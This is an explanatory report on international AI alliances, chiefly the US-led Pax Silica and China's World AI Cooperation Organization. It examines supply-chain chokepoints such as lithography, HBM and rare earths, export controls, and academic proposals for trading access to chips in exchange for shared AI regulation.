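# Alliances for AI governance and technology supply chains

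## The AI supply chain and who controls it

An AI alliance is a group of governments whose cooperation on artificial intelligence centers on the technology of one country, the lead state. The lead state usually offers the other members chips, AI models, investment or a role in its supply chains, and in return expects them to adopt some of its policies, for example on what they export and whom they buy from. The two main alliances are Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July 2026.

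A lead state has something to trade because no country makes everything that AI needs. Building and running AI requires minerals, energy, chips, data centres, networks, models and applications, layers that the industry calls the AI stack. Firms in different countries specialise in different layers, and some firms have almost no competitors. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where a single region controls over 65% of the world market. A step is a chokepoint when so few firms or states control it that they can cut others off. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* argues that even the United States cannot secure the hardware, networks and minerals alone, and that this is one reason for having an alliance.

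### One chip, from ore to model

Chips are mostly silicon, which is abundant, but making and running them also takes much scarcer materials. Some semiconductors contain gallium or germanium. The strong permanent magnets in electric motors and hard drives contain rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Rare earths are easier to mine than to process. After mining, companies crush and mill the ore, concentrate it, separate the mixture into individual oxides, and turn the oxides into metals and then into alloy powders for magnets. The International Energy Agency (IEA) calls separation the technical core of this work. By its figures, China accounted for 60% of the world's mining of magnet rare earths in 2024, 91% of the refining, and an even larger share of finished magnets.

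Beyond rare earths, China also holds more than 75% of refining capacity for gallium, germanium, graphite and magnesium, according to a study of 19 critical minerals reported by Business Standard (2025). The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds that the top refining country's share of output across the main energy minerals averaged a record 70% in 2025. But neither great power controls every input. Conflict in the Middle East affected chipmakers by disrupting helium production in Qatar, the largest exporter.

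Next, American firms, above all Nvidia and AMD, design the processors using specialised software from companies such as Synopsys in the United States and Siemens in Germany. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute, meaning the processing power available to train and run models, to Nvidia's chips. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and China's Huawei supplies a small but growing share.

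Chip factories use light to print designs onto silicon wafers. This step, called lithography, is the narrowest point in the whole supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. It also has 98.7% of the market for the older immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Chipmakers can use immersion DUV machines to make chips of the 7-nanometre (nm) generation by exposing each wafer several times, but more advanced chips effectively require EUV. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML has about 5,100 suppliers. Slightly more companies make the other chipmaking tools. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with $27.5 billion in revenue, ahead of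 Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Tokyo Electron is Japanese and the other three are American. Japan also leads in the ultra-pure materials that chip factories use.

Most chip designers own no factory and hire a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make their chips. In the second quarter of 2026, Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue, South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These figures cover all types of chips and understate TSMC's position in AI, since Stanford HAI finds that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

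AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory placed beside the processor to keep a model's parameters close to the circuits that use them. Three companies make nearly all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. *Samsung Electronics Expected to Pass SK Hynix in Third-Quarter HBM Revenue* (Kwon, 2026, in Korean) reports the investment bank Bernstein's estimate that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Either way, a South Korean company leads the market. China's CXMT does not appear in the HBM ranking, although its share of ordinary working memory (DRAM) rose from 4% to 10% in a year.

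Packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. This is difficult for AI chips, and TSMC leads the field with a process called CoWoS. Zeng (2026), of the research firm IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000 wafers a month and that excess orders still go to other companies. Routine packaging and testing happen mostly in China, Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines, Singapore and Mexico.

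The finished units go into data centres. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. In May 2025 it had about three-quarters of the computing performance in AI clusters and China had 15%, according to the research group Epoch AI. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

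The model is the last layer of the supply chain. Using Epoch AI's database of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models. But models are the hardest layer to withhold, because some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and no government can easily take these back once they are published.

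### Who holds which chokepoint

The United States leads in chip design, several kinds of chipmaking tools and data centres. Its partners control the tightest chokepoints in chip production: the Netherlands controls lithography, Taiwan advanced fabrication and packaging, South Korea most high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Japan key materials. Washington can therefore cut off a rival only if these governments cooperate. China is strongest earlier in the chain, in refining, and especially in the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium, where the Elcano Royal Institute describes a near monopoly.

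Both sides turn these positions into policy through export controls, which are laws that ban or require a licence for selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In 2019 the United States pressed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and no EUV machine has entered China since. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, as Low and colleagues note, but later restrictions stopped many advanced models. China's most advanced chips remain at 7 nm. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips.

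China's main counterpart to these rules is its requirement, introduced in April 2025, for licences to export seven rare earths. Some foreign carmakers had to cut or stop production temporarily. In October 2025 Beijing announced much wider controls, which added five more rare earths and covered foreign products containing Chinese material. It paused these a month later, after a summit between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. The pause was due to end in November 2026, but Beijing extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiate over trade, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April 2025 licence requirements, including those for dysprosium and terbium, remain in force, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes. China has also suspended a separate ban on selling gallium,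 germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but still bans sales to American military users, according to the Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

### Why a chokepoint gives bargaining power

An input that accounts for little of a product's price can still give its supplier a lot of power over buyers. Rare earths make up about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). A carmaker would pay several times the usual price to keep its production line running, but it has to stop the line if there is no other supplier. The IEA estimates that China's October 2025 controls, if fully enacted, could put $6.5 trillion of annual production outside China at risk. Governments can use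 such controls as leverage because the seller gives up little revenue while the buyer could lose a great deal. They can do this without cutting off supply, as China's two-month extensions illustrate. The controls are ready, and their return depends partly on how the talks go.

A lead state can also use this difference to benefit members, by promising that they will keep their supply when others lose theirs. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets Pax Silica this way. It distinguishes allies, which take part in the supply chain, from clients, which only buy from it, and expects allies to be supplied first in a disruption. This priority is a club good, a benefit that members share and that can be withheld from outsiders.

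### Why the power fades

This kind of bargaining power lasts only while the other side has no alternative, and each use of it gives them a reason to build one. Governments more than quadrupled their public finance commitments for critical minerals between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion. Over the same period, new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia reduced the top supplier's share of rare earth refining from over 90% to 85%. The IEA projects that this share will fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects arrive on time, which would still be a chokepoint. Investors outside China have favoured mines over the later steps, so planned refining capacity would handle only about two-thirds of the ore expected in 2035, and planned magnet production only a third. Few firms outside China sell the processing equipment.

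Lithography is the test case for China. In June 2026 Low and colleagues used ASML's history to forecast that Chinese immersion DUV machines would be in large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, and EUV machines in the late 2030s. Within weeks came news that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass production of immersion DUV machines, with first deliveries in 2026 to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day, and ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the news as an embarrassment for the forecast. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the forecast concerns machines that make 7 nm chips in commercial volume, whereas Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes a move towards limited commercial deployment. China's weak point is volume. James (2026),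 in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares about five Chinese lithography machines a year with ASML's 130. The news is good evidence that the DUV chokepoint has begun to loosen, but it does little to show that the chokepoint will soon be gone.

A Chinese EUV machine is further off. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown a prototype light source and promises a commercial product in three to five years, but specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. Commercial production with ASML's EUV tools began 13 years after the company shipped the first ones in 2006. One of the specialists, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the Chinese announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are futile. If he is right, even an unfinished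 machine gives China some leverage in negotiations.

Buyers can also turn to a rival supplier before its chips match the best ones. Countries outside Pax Silica can still buy American chips on American terms, but the Elcano Royal Institute expects many non-aligned states to end up with Chinese hardware. How much this matters depends on how AI develops. If the best models keep needing the newest chips, whoever controls those chips keeps the advantage. If cheaper chips can run models good enough for most purposes, making chips quickly and at low cost matters more, and China gains. The lead state also has a commercial reason not to restrict sales too tightly, since Nvidia's sales abroad help pay for its next generation of chips. Refusing to sell gives outsiders a reason to buy from the rival, but selling to everyone reduces the advantage members have over outsiders.

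### Three aims in one alliance

Governments form such alliances for three purposes, which official language tends to run together:

- securing supplies, so that members keep getting minerals, chips and energy when someone cuts them off;
- denying technology to a rival, so that it cannot build or buy the most capable systems;
- setting rules for AI, such as common standards for the safety, security or use of AI systems.

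Securing supply, denying technology to a rival and setting rules for AI each call for a different membership. More suppliers make supply safer, so an alliance for that purpose gains from admitting countries with mines, refineries, ports or packaging plants, whatever their technical level. Denial requires only the few states that hold a chokepoint, but all of them must take part, and their companies lose sales. ASML and the South Korean memory makers both gave up business in China under American pressure. Rules for AI cover more of the world's systems when more developers accept them, which is an argument for including the rival that a policy of denial shuts out.

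Pax Silica has elements of all three. Bean presents it as a way to make supply chains resilient and to prevent China and Russia from dominating the technology. He also mentions a joint statement on AI that 35 economies signed alongside its second summit, and notes the complaint that the group lacks focus. The Elcano Royal Institute explains the original membership by each country's place at the technological frontier or its capital, and that smaller group suited denial fairly well. By Bean's count, the group included 24 countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, after the June 2026 summit, which makes it look more like an alliance for supply.

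The two main cases belong to this sequence:

- **2019:** the Netherlands, under American pressure, blocks the sale of an EUV machine to China.
- **2023:** China introduces export controls on gallium and germanium.
- **April and October 2025:** China imposes controls on rare earths and then announces the wider set, which it pauses in November.
- **11 December 2025:** governments sign the Pax Silica declaration in Washington.
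- **June 2026:** the US State Department hosts the second Pax Silica summit.
- **July 2026:** China founds the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- **9 November 2026:** China extends its pause on the wider rare earth controls to 10 January 2027.

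## Proposals for trading access to AI technology for shared rules

Since 2020, scholars, policy analysts and the head of an AI company have proposed that the countries with the best AI technology share it with governments that accept common rules. Most of the proposals predate both Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization, and no government has founded any of the institutions they describe. They are still useful because they state explicitly what members would have to do in return for chips and what would happen to a member that broke its commitments.

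### When a state joins

A government that is thinking of joining such a group can compare what membership would bring with the best it could do elsewhere. It gains by joining if

A + F − C − pL > O

where:

- A is the value of access that outsiders lack, for example to advanced chips;
- F is finance, such as loans, grants and investment;
- C is the cost of alignment, meaning the cost of adopting the lead state's policies on exports, investment or suppliers;
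- p is the chance that the lead state later withdraws the access;
- L is the loss to the member if it does;
- O is the best outside offer, from a rival lead state or from staying independent.

In an invented example, A = 10, F = 1, C = 4, p = 0.2, L = 15 and O = 3. The left side is 10 + 1 − 4 − 3 = 4, which is more than O, so the state joins. If p rises to 0.3, the left side falls to 2.5 and the state declines, even though the lead state offers the same chips and money. The decision changes when p reaches about 0.27. L is larger than A in this example because a member that loses access also loses what it has built around that access, such as data centres designed for one company's chips. It may also have turned away other suppliers by then.

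If outsiders can buy the same technology, membership brings only some priority or convenience, and A falls to 2. With p back at 0.2, the left side is −4. Even if L fell to zero because a former member could buy what it had lost, membership would be worth 2 + 1 − 4 = −1. To attract this state, the lead state would have to pay it a lot or ask very little of it.

States may also be free to join both camps. Joining one then no longer means giving up O, so each membership only has to be worth more than zero. At p = 0.3, the state that turned down a membership worth 2.5 would now take it alongside the rival's offer and get 5.5 in all, if the benefits simply add up. A lead state can respond by forbidding members to join the rival, which makes them give up O again. It may also trust members that join both camps less and cut them off sooner. In this example, membership loses all its value once p passes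 0.47.

The condition assumes that a government carefully weighs what it gains against what it gives up, and it does not cover governments that sign under military or trade pressure. Its values are guesses, especially p, which depends on who governs the lead state in five or ten years. But it helps show which term a proposal is meant to change and whether the proposal makes another term worse.

### Clubs, penalties and chokepoints

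Economists have studied similar bargains since James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), which analysed club goods such as a shared swimming pool. William Nordhaus applied the idea to treaties in *Climate Clubs* (2015). A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, while other countries share the benefit even if they make no cuts. Nordhaus proposed that members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his model of 15 regions, no coalition with substantial cuts was stable without a penalty, but a tariff of a few percent could sustain a large one. Coalitions were harder to sustain at higher carbon prices, because the cost of cutting emissions rises while the penalty for staying out stays the same.

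Nordhaus's tariff lowers O by making it more expensive to stay outside, while withholding chips from outsiders raises A. Any group with a large market can use a tariff, but only governments that control a chokepoint can withhold chips. AI safety resembles climate policy in that a badly regulated system in one country can do harm in others. An important difference is that the lead state in an AI alliance controls much of the benefit and can take it back, whereas no member of a climate club owns the benefit.

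Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks for finance and data tend to grow around a few hubs, because users benefit from joining the hubs that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and shut others out. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that banks use to send payment messages. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials searched SWIFT's data for terrorist finance. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions, which the United States had pressed for.

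Applied to AI, their argument implies that A and L rise together, because a member with better access builds more on it and has more to lose. A lead state that wants to ask a lot of its members therefore has to convince them that p is low. Its promise alone is weak evidence, since the lead state could break it.

### The proposals side by side

The proposals became more demanding over time. *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Cohen and Fontaine, 2020) proposed an informal summit of twelve democracies, the T-12. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries, backed by trade bans against those without a certificate. In 2024 the proposals turned to chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggested sharing the benefits of AI with states that regulate it. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei,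 chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente" of democracies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) worked out a Secure Chips Agreement and a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed plan for a joint project and includes a draft treaty. Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people.

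| Proposal | Members | Offer | Obligations | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-12, Cohen and Fontaine | Twelve democracies, later about 20 | Shared information, joint investment, a say in standards | Coordinate technology policy | Political promises only |
| Certification, Trager and colleagues | Any state that meets the standards | Trade in AI products, possibly chips | Regulate civilian AI to a common minimum | Import and export bans |
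| Chips for Peace, O'Keefe | US and democratic allies at the core, open to most states | Chips, models, aid or cash | Regulate, share benefits, control exports | Inspection, peer review, expulsion |
| Entente, Amodei | A coalition of democracies that keeps widening | Benefits of powerful AI | Support the coalition's strategy | Denial of chips, military superiority |
| Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield | Chip-producing states first, then any that comply | Advanced chips in large numbers | Regulate large training runs, track chips | Refusal of chips |
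| Allied partnership, Belfield | US, democratic allies, leading companies | Access to jointly trained models | Money, chips, talent, energy, strict security | Chips go first, or only, to the project |
| International AGI project, Forethought | Nine founders, others may buy in | Profits, votes, advanced chips | No very large training run without approval | Exclusion from AI trade |

### A summit of democracies

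Cohen and Fontaine modelled their proposed group on the G7. The G7 grew out of an informal meeting in 1973, when the US Treasury Secretary, George Shultz, invited his French, British and West German counterparts to the White House library. The new group would have twelve members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Finland, Sweden, Israel, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia. It would have no large secretariat and no duty of mutual defence. It would begin by exchanging information on supply chains and agreeing standards for technologies such as facial recognition. Later it would impose joint export controls on chipmaking equipment and set up a consortium to finance moving chip production out of China.

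Members would give up little by joining, and the lead state would have little to withdraw. But A is also small, since outsiders can read published standards and buy most of the same products. The founding list also omits the Netherlands and Taiwan, which appear only as later candidates despite the chokepoints they hold. A parallel plan from CNAS (2020), the Washington think tank that Fontaine heads, included the Netherlands and the European Union among its core members, but not Taiwan.

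Feldstein, in *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise*, objected that the group was too small. Its members were mostly rich democracies, and it left out countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, which would help decide whether Chinese technology spread in their regions. He also thought the agenda was too broad, because a group that denies technology to China needs a different structure from one that promotes democratic norms. And the European Union, rather than its member states, now decides most digital policy in Europe. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, raised a related worry at a launch event recorded in CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020). She said that picking individual EU countries could weaken the Union.

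Cohen and Fontaine anticipated some of these objections. They argued that the G7 lacks important technology powers, the G20 includes autocracies, and NATO is mainly about European security. They also proposed inviting Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa within about five years. That partly answers Feldstein's complaint, but these countries would join after the founders had set the agenda.

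No government convened the T-12 that Cohen and Fontaine proposed. Pax Silica also brings partners together around American technology. It is already larger than they hoped the T-12 would become, but it does not select members for being democracies.

### Certificates backed by trade bans

Trager and his co-authors, who came from universities, think tanks and Microsoft, started from a different problem. AI systems can cause harm across borders, so one country's good regulation does not protect it from another country's neglect. Their remedy was an International AI Organization, which would work as follows:

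1. States agree on minimum standards for civilian AI, starting with the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and regulates its own companies.
3. The organisation checks how well the state does this, and certifies the state as a whole.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting chips to those states.
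5. In the stricter version, a state has to put these bans into its law before it can get a certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each government would usually rather leave enforcement to others. Under this rule, a government that stops enforcing the bans risks losing its own certificate, so states could avoid enforcement only by acting together. The United Nations agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force on money laundering, offer partial precedents. Certifying countries also means that companies reveal their secrets only to their national regulator. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of states that cannot afford a capable regulator, which would lower C.

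Because the bans close markets to outsiders, this proposal lowers O, much as Nordhaus's tariff does. It should also keep p lower than a scheme run by one country would, since the organisation's governing board would include members from both leading and other AI states. But outsiders can ignore the scheme if only a few small markets start it. Trager and colleagues suggest beginning with a small group and expanding, which would work only if the group included at least one very large market. The import ban is also harder to apply now than in 2023, because AI contributes to so much software and design that customs officers would struggle to tell which goods contain AI from an uncertified country.

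Governments have not created the organisation, and they still disagree about which AI systems to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but diverge on nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or the type of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold. A certifying body can accept different laws that achieve the same result, as the Financial Action Task Force does, but it would first need agreement on which models the laws have to cover.

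### Chips as the reward

O'Keefe's title alludes to "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses. O'Keefe asks members to commit to regulating frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits, and using mainly export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undermining either effort. The countries that gain most from AI would pay for the benefits, which could include subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. He wants recipients to help write the terms, partly because China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

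A member could accept these benefits, such as chips and model weights (the trained parameters of a model), and then leave the agreement. O'Keefe says that benefit-sharing has to withstand such defection, but he leaves the design open. Belfield has a partial answer for chips. They become outdated within a few years, so a country cannot become independent by stockpiling them, and a government that breaks the rules can lose the next delivery. This does not apply to model weights, because a country can keep using a copy.

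Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes exports of nuclear material conditional on inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. An equivalent agency for AI would set safeguards, and members would refuse to sell large numbers of advanced chips to countries that failed to meet them. He would introduce the controls in stages, starting with a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start it. Random audits would follow, and then features built into the chips. One such feature estimates a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded signal, since the reply would take longer if smugglers had moved the chip farther away.

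He thinks this is manageable for two reasons. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The rules would also cover less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so they would not affect most of the industry.

The narrow scope also limits what the agreement can offer. Most governments will never train a frontier model. They want to run good models, and for many uses they can do so on older chips or with open-weight models. For these countries, A is close to zero. C is also low because the rules apply only to very large training runs, but this narrow coverage means the agreement gives them little reason to regulate anything else. The offer matters most to rich buyers of advanced chips, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield names as countries that might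 resent the limits. O'Keefe's broader benefits would reach more countries, but the leading members in his proposal have not agreed to bear the cost.

Both plans also depend on the value of O. In 2024 Belfield wrote that China was years, if not decades, away from a complete domestic chip supply chain. O'Keefe warned that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built one and did not join. China's progress on DUV machines, though limited so far, strengthens O'Keefe's warning.

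American policy uses chips as leverage, but without O'Keefe and Belfield's most important condition, that importing countries regulate their most powerful AI. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into tiers, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that Washington should keep some form of tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland better, act against smuggling and use chips to make deals with undecided states. CNAS (2025) recommended building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute. These bargains concern security and the American lead.

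### The entente of democracies

Amodei's version is more openly a plan for winning. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. He hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same terms.

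This could be attractive to a country with no AI industry of its own, because A is high and the country has no rival programme to give up. For China, however, C would include giving up its attempt to lead in AI, and L would be enormous because it would come to depend on its main rival for an essential technology. China would also have good reason to think p is high. It would therefore join only if the coalition's lead became so large that staying outside looked worse than this dependence.

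These proposals depend heavily on whether chip controls can hold China back for long enough. In an interview with ChinaTalk about the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Amodei said that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to build models at or near the frontier. He said that whether it stayed there would depend on how many chips it could get.

In January 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in a longer essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to The Decoder, its central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Such a limit would help lower p for smaller members, provided they could check that the leading members were keeping to it. Governments have not turned the entente into a treaty. The United States and its allies use export controls to pursue the entente's aim of denying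 access to AI technology, but they have not made a matching promise to share the benefits.

### Giving allies a share of the project

A lead state can also reduce the risk to its partners by letting them own part of the technology. Belfield's allied partnership would pool money to train frontier models that few companies could afford alone. He expected the cost of a training run to rise from $10–100 million in 2024 to $10–100 billion within a decade, with the computing cluster costing about ten times more. He bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and allies buy into at different tiers. Allies that pay more get more technology, more contracts and earlier deliveries.

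In this partnership the United States would still make most decisions. Allies would receive notice, give advice and be free to leave. Belfield thinks they would have some influence because the United States needs their factories, engineers and energy. They could threaten to build a rival project from Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers a rival project a poor second choice, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection. The Manhattan Project shows the risk for allies. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States shut them out of decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

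Forethought tries to write such protections into the rules of a proposed international AGI project. Its earlier paper *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that the satellite organisation Intelsat showed how allies could gain real influence in a project that the United States controlled. The nine founders of the AGI project would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work to one or more AI companies and fund training runs several times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Taiwan could join but would not be a founder, which Forethought hopes would make Chinese membership more likely.

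The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries that follow the rules and offers the remaining 23% for sale. Votes are proportional to shares, but companies that buy shares get no vote. The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

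The allies' protection depends heavily on that second requirement, and the draft treaty in the appendix leaves it out. If two-thirds of all shares had to vote in favour, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. Unless later members supported it, it would need nearly all the other founders' shares. If only voting shares counted and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 67.5% of the vote (52 of 77) and could make major decisions alone. Forethought admits that many of its specifics are probably wrong, but this one determines whether the allies have any veto.

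It also proposes physical safeguards. Half the computing capacity would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. These measures lower p more convincingly than a promise would, because a government that seized the project could be left without a working model.

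In return, members would need permission for any training run above 10^27 operations and would have to show that the resulting model could not automate much of AI research. Non-members that followed the same limit would get a share of profits, paid access to models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

Whether governments would accept these terms depends on what they expect from AI. A country with a strong AI industry would give up a great deal by handing frontier development to a joint project, but it might still agree if it thought that staying outside meant losing control of its future. Forethought considers an agreement more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve itself very rapidly, but thinks they are more likely to see AI as a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet. The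 note's author does not currently plan to continue this research.

### Would such an alliance speed up a race with China?

Critics of the entente argue that it would create the danger it is meant to prevent. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls it a delusion and argues that the United States cannot win a race to AGI because neither side knows how to control what it would build. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei's 2026 essay for ignoring the security dilemma, in which measures one country considers defensive look like aggression to another, which responds in kind. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI lab instead.

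Belfield replies that American controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access by accepting inspections. He also thinks a project with many partners would be less frightening than an American one, because a surprise attack would be harder to plan in secret. The partners could also share edited safety assessments with Beijing. Forethought adds that a secure lead would let developers pause for a few months at dangerous moments.

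The point about pausing is an answer to Tegmark only if the leaders use their lead to slow down and a few months is enough to solve the problem. Belfield's route back to chip access faces a political difficulty because Washington restricts chips largely to limit Chinese capabilities, and it could still have that motive if China met every safety standard. Chinese officials would therefore have reason to expect further conditions after meeting the first set.

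### What if the lead state abuses its position?

A powerful leader could exploit its partners, and the proposals offer different safeguards against this. O'Keefe suggests that members agree on procedures to keep the strongest among them from acting unilaterally. Belfield relies on consultation and on allies' freedom to leave, while Forethought relies on voting rules and kill switches.

Freedom to leave protects some members far more than others. If the Netherlands or South Korea left, the project would lose chipmaking equipment or memory chips that it could not easily replace. A country that only buys chips would mostly hurt itself by leaving. Cohen and Fontaine, O'Keefe and Forethought all want to bring in developing countries, but few of these countries have anything the lead state urgently needs. For them, a low p would have to come from rules that bind the lead state. Only the plans of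 Trager's team and Forethought describe such rules in much detail.

Belfield also expects his proposal to face the criticism that many states have made of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He answers that chip controls already affect the whole world and have support from both American parties. This is a fair point about what is politically likely, but it gives an excluded government no reason to consider the arrangement legitimate.

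### Can members keep the technology inside?

A also shrinks if the technology leaks. Belfield concedes that controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip production and training methods that need less compute. In 2024 he judged that smuggling was small in scale, and he expects registries and random audits to keep it small because a data centre for frontier training needs too many chips to hide easily. That reasoning applies better to large training clusters than to the smaller numbers of chips a country needs to run a finished model.

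Model weights are harder to contain than chips. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Stopping a leading state's intelligence service requires the highest levels, which involve vetting staff and working in sealed rooms. O'Keefe would require members to protect their weights and would put export controls on the weights of high-risk models. Members would then have to ban their own developers from openly publishing such models, but a developer outside the group could still publish a comparable one.

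Better training methods create another gap, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Belfield accepts that his approach would lose much of its purpose if developers no longer needed huge clusters for the best models. Forethought would let its proposed organisation change the limit of 10^27 operations as methods improve. A lower limit would bring more companies and countries under the rules and raise C for members that had expected the rules to apply only to a few giant firms.

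## Pax Silica: its declarations and its members

Pax Silica began with a much simpler structure than the plans described so far, which came with certificates, audits or voting shares. Governments join by signing a political declaration of about 550 words, which sets up no secretariat, budget or voting procedure. In November 2026, ten of these governments signed a second declaration, which goes further on protecting technology. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, designed the initiative.

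### The December 2025 declaration

The founding declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, has 13 paragraphs. In the first four, the signatories affirm their commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recall President Trump's call for the United States to build lasting economic alliances. They also recognise that reliable supply chains are indispensable and that AI is reorganising the world economy, and they expect AI to raise demand for energy, minerals, manufacturing and hardware. None of this requires governments to act. The only remark about the AI systems themselves is that "trustworthy" ones are essential to security and prosperity, but the signatories do not explain what makes a system trustworthy.

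The next four paragraphs concern business. The signatories declare a "shared vision" of a closer economic partnership and encourage joint work on eight parts of the supply chain: applications, frontier models, networks, compute and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, logistics, mineral processing and energy. They also support a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers and vendors. They look mainly to private companies for money and ideas, and no government pledges any funds.

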